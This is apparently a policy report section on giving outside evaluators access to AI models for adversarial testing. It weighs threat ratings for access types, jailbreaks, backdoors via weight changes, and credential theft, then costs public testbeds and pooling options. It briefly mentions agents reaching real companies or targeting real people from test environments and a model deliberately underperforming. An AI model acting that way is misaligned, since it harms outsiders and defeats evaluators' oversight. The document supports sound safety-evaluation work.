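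The open model is only a partial substitute. Some jailbreaks work on models from several developers, so an attack that succeeds on the open model is worth trying on the closed one. But the closed model's filters, account checks and monitoring also affect whether criminals can misuse it, and the open model has none of these. Developers should therefore admit a few independent evaluators to restricted programmes from the start, with permission to attack these safeguards.

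### How outside access can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues support outside testing, but their report for RUSI contains the most detailed case for limiting it. They held three workshops, consulted 39 experts in all, and found that developers grant access case by case, under inconsistent security standards and without a common vocabulary. Developers limit access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without what they need for a good test.

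The table shows part of their matrix, which rates eight kinds of access against a list of threats. A dash means the matrix has no rating.

| Access | Model theft | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
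| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous privilege. A jailbreak lasts only for one conversation, but someone who can alter the weights can remove a safeguard or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Evaluators who need to fine-tune a model should therefore work on a separate copy.

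Stolen credentials threaten nearly every kind of access. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had taken digital keys from a chatbot connected to the business software Salesforce and used them to extract large amounts of customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Research access has also led to a leak. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and they soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network.

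A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. Sending queries is rated high for safety bypass because a jailbreaker has to send them, but the public can send them too, so letting an evaluator do so adds almost no risk. To judge the added risk, a developer should compare what the evaluator could do with what any customer can already do.

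Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and most of their examples don't involve evaluators. The project was funded by Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, which is some reason for caution. The report also leaves out government testers, who receive some of the deepest access.

An evaluator who receives a capable model without safeguards has to be able to contain it as well as protect it from theft. Agents run by AISI targeted real people in July 2026, even though AISI is a well-funded government institute.

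### Does better testing require more risk of theft?

Supporters and opponents of wider access are both generally right: it makes results more reliable and theft more likely. However, a particular access privilege may have one effect without the other.

Test results are more reliable when testers have more time, can turn off the model's filters and can see its raw reasoning. None of this requires giving them the weights. It does carry other risks, since a criminal who stole a tester's login could use the model without its filters. Even white-box tests don't require giving testers a copy of the model, because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and either let testers request particular measurements through an interface or have them work on site.

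Giving testers access can still conflict with protecting the model. Researchers have worked out details of a closed model's size and structure from its token probabilities, and a competitor can train an imitation on enough of its answers. A developer can cap the number of queries to prevent this, but a cap also makes rare failures harder to detect. The right cap depends on what is being tested, and it should be highest for tests of rare failures.

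Time limits on accounts cost much less. Suppose 50 outside groups have one account each, and each account has an independent 1% chance of being stolen per year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 39%. If every account expires after four weeks, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance falls to about 4%. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, along with hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins.

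Graded access builds on this by giving each tester only the access their question requires. It is a good compromise, but it is partly circular. Charnock and colleagues reserve the deepest access for models with very large jumps in capability, and the purpose of a test is often to find out whether a model has made such a jump. A developer that expects no jump would offer shallow access, and the shallow test might then miss one.

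One way around this is for the developer and evaluators to agree in advance on what would trigger deeper access. Evaluators could begin with black-box access, with safeguards off and the model's raw reasoning visible. If the model solved a cyber range that its predecessor couldn't, or its reasoning suggested that it was deliberately underperforming, the developer would have to grant the next level of access and extend the deadline. Neither side could then change the terms after seeing the first results.

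Small groups would still struggle to qualify. A university laboratory may have the best idea for an attack but lack a secure room, staff screening or a lawyer to negotiate a contract. The sponsors that Longpre and colleagues propose could provide these for many groups. Developers would have to accept a broad range of sponsors, though, because a developer that chose every sponsor could keep out its critics.

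## Publicly run testing facilities and the case for pooling

A university group without a secure room or the staff to guard one can sometimes use a publicly funded facility. It can also apply for free computing time or credits to spend on companies' models. Most of these schemes began as support for network security, energy or general science, so they cover some costs of an adversarial evaluation well and others hardly at all.

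### SPHERE's hardware and users

SPHERE is a testbed for computer security and privacy research. The University of Southern California (USC), Northeastern University and the University of Utah are building it with $18 million from the US National Science Foundation, according to USC Viterbi's *New 4-Year Construction Project To Create an Open Cybersecurity Testbed* (2023). It replaces DETERLab, a USC testbed that more than 1,000 researchers used over two decades.

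The table combines the planned numbers from an early 2026 poster by Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues with the opening dates from Mirkovic and Balenson's *SPHERE* (2026). The last column lists possible uses for each type in a test of an AI agent.

| Equipment | Planned number | First available | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers | 192 | October 2025 | A company network for the agent to attack |
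| Small embedded computers | 912 | January 2026 | Phones, tablets and similar devices on that network |
| Servers with GPUs, the processors that run AI models | 10 | April 2025 | Running an open-weight model |
| Smart-home and other connected devices | 500 | August 2025 | A house that the agent controls or attacks |
| Industrial controllers | 15 | October 2025 | A model of a water plant or pipeline |
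| Programmable network cards | 32 | March 2026 | A defence that filters the agent's traffic |

Much of this equipment was still missing when the poster appeared. Outside users could access about a third of the general-purpose servers and just over 100 of the connected devices.

SPHERE is free to researchers and teachers for non-profit use, as Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson (2024) explain in *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure*. Users reserve machines, get full control of them for as long as they need, and connect them in a small private network where they can run malware. About 150 researchers and 1,000 students were using it in early 2026. Companies and government agencies can also test security products there.

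SPHERE offers three levels of internet access. Most experiments get ordinary web access and can log in to outside machines, because researchers need to install software. Riskier work, such as measurements across the whole internet, gets wider access with automated monitoring. The most dangerous experiments run in complete isolation. An agent with hacking tools belongs in isolation, because ordinary access would give it the kind of open connection that let agents reach real companies from Irregular's environments.

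Few people seem to have used SPHERE to evaluate AI so far. Of the eight different user papers on SPHERE's *Outreach* page, most concern networks and only one is mainly about AI. SPHERE's ten GPU servers are too few for many groups to run large models at once. Its advantage for AI evaluators is that it can place a model in a realistic network, which an ordinary supercomputer centre can't easily provide.

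### Keeping published experiments in working order

Security conferences encourage authors to submit an *artifact*, the code and data behind a paper, and volunteers check that it runs. SPHERE lets authors and reviewers run artifacts on the same machines. For its 2026 symposium, IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, required authors to test their code on public infrastructure where possible. Reviewers evaluated more than half of the artifacts on SPHERE.

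The most useful artifacts can become *representative experimentation environments*, complete set-ups that other researchers can start and change. According to SPHERE's *Collaborate* page, the work must already be published, and the package must fully reproduce at least one set of its results. Other researchers must have reused it in at least two publications, or it must show strong potential for reuse. SPHERE pays students $5,000 a month for up to three months to move an environment onto its machines.

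The University of Florida provides a collection of artifacts from machine-learning security papers. The collection probably grew out of *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which studied the reproducibility of such papers at the leading security conferences.

Suppose one of these papers describes a program that detects malicious network traffic and an attack that evades it. The stored environment would hold the trained detector, the recorded traffic, the attack, and a script that sets up the machines and runs the experiment. A second team could start it, confirm the published detection rate, and then substitute its own attack without changing anything else. SPHERE also logs users' manual steps so they can script them later, and checks packages for missing parts.

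This works because the whole experiment fits on SPHERE's machines. SPHERE can't store a closed model, so in AI security the library is most useful for experiments on open-weight models and on detectors that researchers have trained themselves.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

SPHERE lends equipment and leaves the testing to the user, whereas Mjölnir also supplies the attacks. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir in April 2026 to test AI models that help run and plan the power grid. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model, choose adversarial tests and see how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data. They can also compare several models under the same attacks. The testbed is open to utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers, national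 laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations".

Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast the next day's electricity demand. Both normally have an error of 2%. When an attacker slightly alters the weather data, model A's error rises to 3% and model B's to 15%. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown no difference between them, but this result gives the utility a good reason to prefer A. The utility still doesn't know how A would do against an attack designed for A. The department hasn't named the attacks in its announcement or said whether they adapt to each model.

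Uploading a model also requires its files. A utility has the files for a forecasting model it trained or bought outright, but not for a closed language model that runs on a developer's servers.

In July the Department of Energy added Stormbreaker, which tests language models and agents in power systems and industrial control. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In *configuration transfer*, testers change one part of the set-up, such as the agent's instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In *limit discovery*, they make a scenario harder until the model fails. Both methods avoid a weakness of fixed benchmarks, which change only the model and so are little help to an operator who already has one and needs to decide which tools to give it.

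### Public compute, grants and company credits

Groups that have their own environment mostly need model tokens, processors and money for wages. In the United States, the main public source of tokens and processors is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators.

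NAIRR combines government supercomputers with donations from companies. Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, and Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* announced a million hours on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Anthropic and OpenAI also contribute, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists credits for their models among the benefits. These model credits are the most relevant donations for testing closed models.

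*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes how to apply. A US-based team writes a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches successful proposals to resources. The decision takes up to three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Smaller "start-up" requests get an answer within two weeks, but these projects last at most three months. NAIRR includes testing models for security among its examples of suitable work.

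The full process is slow for this field. OpenAI gave three months' notice before it withdrew GPT-4o, so a team could lose its target while waiting for an answer. NAIRR also requires projects to share their results openly, which may be awkward for a team that wants to hold back working attacks. Credits don't by themselves give permission to attack the donor's model.

In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, allocates time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,444 GPUs. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes:

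- *Gateway* gives researchers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months.
- *Rapid Access* gives small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 hours over three months.
- *Open Access* gives between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours over six or twelve months.

The 2026 *AI open access call*, which closed in July, had 8 million hours to distribute, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Its priorities were scientific fields such as fusion, materials and medicine. They did not include security evaluation, though an evaluator could perhaps have applied under the heading for new AI methods and tools. The call used a partial lottery to choose among strong proposals and provided no money.

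The European Union's EuroHPC programme also gives researchers and companies time on shared supercomputers. Like the British scheme, it mainly helps evaluators test models they can run themselves.

None of this covers engineers' wages. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot told applicants, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, to have existing funding for the research itself. Wages usually have to come from an ordinary research grant, such as one from the NSF's cybersecurity programme, whose next deadline is in January 2027. A group may therefore have to win two competitions with different timetables before it can run a test.

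### What the support would buy

The worked budget for an agent test came to about $35,000 with one attempt per goal and $286,000 with 100. Model tokens accounted for $2,400 of the first total and $240,000 of the second.

Michael and Middelkoop present as an excellent example a request for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to answer questions from users of a public data service for a year. At the prices the applicants quote, the 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens they need each month cost $1,375, not $1,335, which brings the year's total to $16,500. For comparison, $16,000 would buy the tokens for six one-attempt tests, but less than 7% of the tokens for a single 100-attempt test.

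Computing time is more useful if the target is an open-weight model. Suppose a server with eight GPUs processes 5,000 tokens a second, counting the text it rereads at each step. The one-attempt test uses 800 million tokens, which would take the server about 44 hours, or 356 GPU hours. The 100-attempt test would take about 35,600 GPU hours.

| Support | One-attempt test | 100-attempt test |
|---|---|---|
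| $16,000 in model credits | All the tokens | 7% of the tokens |
| 10,000 GPU hours (UK Gateway) | All the model's running time | 28% of it |
| 50,000 GPU hours (smallest UK Open Access award) | All of it | All of it |
| Engineering and human labels, $32,400 in either test | Nothing | Nothing |

A group that already has staff can therefore run a small academic test of an open-weight model. It usually can't run a persistent attack on a closed model, because that would require far more credits than the sample request includes, and GPU hours can't replace them.

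### The argument for pooling

If public money can't give every group a complete set of equipment, it might go further on equipment that they share. The case for this has four premises:

1. Different groups pay for much of the same work.
2. They could reuse one another's environments and logs.
3. Results are easier to compare when the tests share the same conditions.
4. One site costs less to secure than many.

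If all four claims hold, funders should pay for shared facilities before separate ones. Each claim is partly true, and each has a drawback.

### Duplicated work and different targets

Overlap can arise even within one organisation, such as the Energy Department. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes four AI security projects, some of them for evaluation tools, funded by the same office as Mjölnir. Another national laboratory, NLR, has been working with Cornell Tech on its own software for attacking AI models. These projects may overlap less than their summaries suggest, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they spend on duplicate work.

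Duplicated work is worth paying for when it checks an important claim, but it is wasteful for ten teams to write the same container settings. If a second team gets the same result with equipment it built itself, readers can be more confident that neither team's equipment was faulty.

The main objection is that targets differ, so each group has to adapt a shared environment to its own. Suppose N groups each need an environment that costs F to build. Separately, they spend NF. If they share one, they spend F once, M on running it, and a each on adapting it to their targets. Sharing is cheaper when

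a < [(N − 1)F − M] / N.

With ten groups, F = $30,000 and M = $60,000, the limit is $21,000, so pooling saves money as long as adapting the environment costs less than 70% of building a new one. Groups that all test email agents should easily meet that condition, but a group testing a pipeline controller probably won't.

In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Huang (2022) proposed a federal testbed at NIST for AI systems that agencies buy. She argued against a uniform set of tests or measures and wanted a team of specialists to decide how to evaluate each system. This would make the results more relevant but give up much of the saving from pooling.

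### Reuse and decay

A stored environment saves nothing if the next team can't make it work. Ballon's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* reports on a 2026 study in which Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson tried to reuse 97 artifacts from two security conferences. Reviewers had already confirmed that each artifact reproduced its paper's results.

Twelve of the 97 verified artifacts were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed hardware or software outside the study's standard environment. The researchers got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour (44% of all 97). Only 23 (24% of all 97) were easy to use, needing less than ten minutes of active work.

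The study probably understates what a determined team could achieve, because the researchers didn't contact the original authors and generally gave up after an hour. Two of the researchers lead SPHERE, which would benefit if funders concluded that research needs shared infrastructure. But the counts are simple, and a facility like SPHERE could supply some of the special hardware that the researchers lacked for 23 artifacts.

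Three artifacts that had worked during the study stopped working within four months. If they were among the 43 and failures continued at that rate, about a fifth of the 43 would stop working within a year. A library therefore needs maintenance staff as well as storage.

*Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) proposes that researchers keep updating artifacts on public infrastructure. The published version would stay frozen so that others can check the paper. Later versions would run on current software, link back to the original and credit each contributor. This works well for ageing software but helps less with a security test that developers have trained models on, which also needs new attacks and scenarios.

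Logs don't decay in this way, since an old transcript stays readable, but they save money only on comparisons with older models.

### Common conditions and common faults

Two teams that use the same network, tool versions and token limits have fewer accidental differences to explain. But shared machines standardise only the environment, so a facility also has to set rules for counting attempts and checking the judge.

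Groups that share a test environment also share its faults. Suppose ten groups each build their own environment, and each environment has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault. On average, one of the ten results will be wrong, and it will probably stand out from the others. If all ten groups use one environment with the same 10% risk, the average number of wrong results is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong and a 90% chance that none are. When all ten are wrong, they agree with one another, so none stands out.

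A well-funded host can check its environment more carefully than a small group. If that cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, the average number of wrong results falls from one to 0.2. Pooling then improves the typical result but makes the rare failure much harder to notice. The Irregular case fit this pattern, since one supplier's mistake affected two developers' tests. A second environment built by a different team is therefore worth paying for when results will influence a release or a law.

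### One guarded site

Of the four premises, the one about security is the most convincing for dangerous tests. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes five people. At $150,000 each, including overheads, they cost $750,000 a year. No small laboratory can afford that, but 50 groups sharing the watch would each pay $15,000 a year.

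A shared site can also get a level of expert help that fifty separate laboratories couldn't all expect. In February 2026, SPHERE spent a week reviewing its defences with Trusted CI, the NSF's centre for cybersecurity. SPHERE reports that the reviewers visited the server rooms in Los Angeles and met the teams at Northeastern and Utah online.

The drawback of pooling is that a central store of attacks is an attractive target for theft. Suppose 20 groups each hold 100 unpublished attacks and each has a 5% chance of a theft in any year. Together they would lose an average of 100 attacks a year. A central store holding all 2,000 attacks, with a 1% annual risk of theft, would lose an average of only 20 a year, but a single theft would take all 2,000.

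The host can reduce that worst case by storing collections separately and running attacks on users' behalf. Mjölnir's design suits this approach, because users bring their models to the attacks and don't necessarily need copies of the attacks. But the uploaded models are valuable too. Thieves who copied a utility's forecasting model could study it in private and prepare an attack on the grid, so the host should delete models after each test unless the owner wants them kept.

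### Who decides what gets tested

The last objection is to the argument's conclusion. Whoever controls a shared facility has some influence over which questions researchers can ask.

NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. A researcher who needs Anthropic's or OpenAI's credits can't do this, so the company may learn of a planned attack on its model before the work starts and take part in the decision on the proposal. There is no public evidence that a company has blocked a proposal for this reason, but researchers may still choose a safer topic if they know the company will be involved in the decision.

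Donors can also stop giving. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". A group whose test depends on one donor's credits could become unable to repeat its own work.

Governments also steer the research they support. The British call favours the government's scientific priorities, and its managers can pause a project to make room for urgent national needs. Both Mjölnir and NAIRR's new operations centre present their work as support for the White House's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Such steering is normal for public funding, but a researcher whose results might embarrass the government would be wise to have another source of support.

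Several independent funders, a written right to publish, and a public list of rejected proposals with the reasons would all help. Giving evaluators money instead of company credits would help even more. A team that buys tokens like any other customer doesn't have to describe its plans to the developer, although the developer's terms still apply and the developer's monitoring may still flag the attack.

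### One facility, a federation or vouchers

Funders can organise sharing in at least three ways. The simplest is one central facility with its own staff, environments and rules, like Mjölnir or the federal testbed that Huang proposed. Users bring a target, and the facility does most of the remaining work.

In a federation, several sites keep their own equipment and connect through common software and formats. SPHERE already works this way internally. A user describes a network on a single website, and software called Merge sends requests to the sites that have the right machines. Each site sets up its part, and dedicated links join the parts into one network. A test could combine smart-home devices at Northeastern with servers at USC. Any facility that follows Merge's interface can join, even if another team runs it on different hardware.

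Merge connects machines, but to compare results, the sites also need a common format for logs and scores, such as the one from Every Eval Ever. They would also benefit from including commercial-style cyber ranges. SPHERE's *Latest News* describes a 2026 seminar on linking ranges with research testbeds, which use similar technology but often operate separately.

Coordination is itself expensive. The NSF has awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for NAIRR's operations centre, which will run a common website, support users and coordinate the organisations that provide resources. If the centre serves new teams at the pilot's rate of about 360 a year, it will cost roughly $19,000 per team, excluding GPU time. That figure also covers training and outreach, so a smaller federation of security testbeds could cost less.

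The third option is a voucher that a group spends on existing services, such as model tokens, cloud machines or a rented cyber range. NAIRR's credits are similar, but each works only with a particular provider.

Which option is cheapest depends on the tests. Suppose a funder has $3 million a year. A central facility spends $850,000 on keeping watch and maintaining environments. Each test costs another $10,000 to adapt, plus the cost of tokens, machines and human labels. If the funder gives out vouchers instead, every group pays the full price in the worked budget.

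| | One-attempt tests per year | 100-attempt tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| Central facility | 144 | 8 |
| Vouchers | 85 | 10 |

The facility does better on small tests because engineering is most of their cost. It has no advantage on large tests, where tokens are most of the cost and sharing an environment saves little. The comparison favors vouchers in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of constant monitoring for them. Groups with vouchers shouldn't run tests that need constant monitoring.

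| Model | Needs it serves | Needs it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Central facility | Dangerous tests that require isolation and a constant watch; groups without engineers or security staff | Unusual targets; an independent check on the facility's own mistakes |
| Federation | Rare equipment; specialised environments; a second site that can repeat a result | Groups with no staff; a single body responsible for containment |
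| Vouchers | Quick tests of new closed models; groups that already have a suitable environment | Permission to attack; a safe place for dangerous tests; equipment that outlasts the award |

A funder can combine these options. Common formats cost little and work with any of the three, so it could require them in every award immediately. It could then reserve the guarded site for people testing agents that might harm outsiders, and give everyone else vouchers. Whatever it builds will need money for upkeep after construction ends. SPHERE entered the final year of its four-year funding in October 2026, and its library of working experiments will last only as long as someone pays to run the machines.
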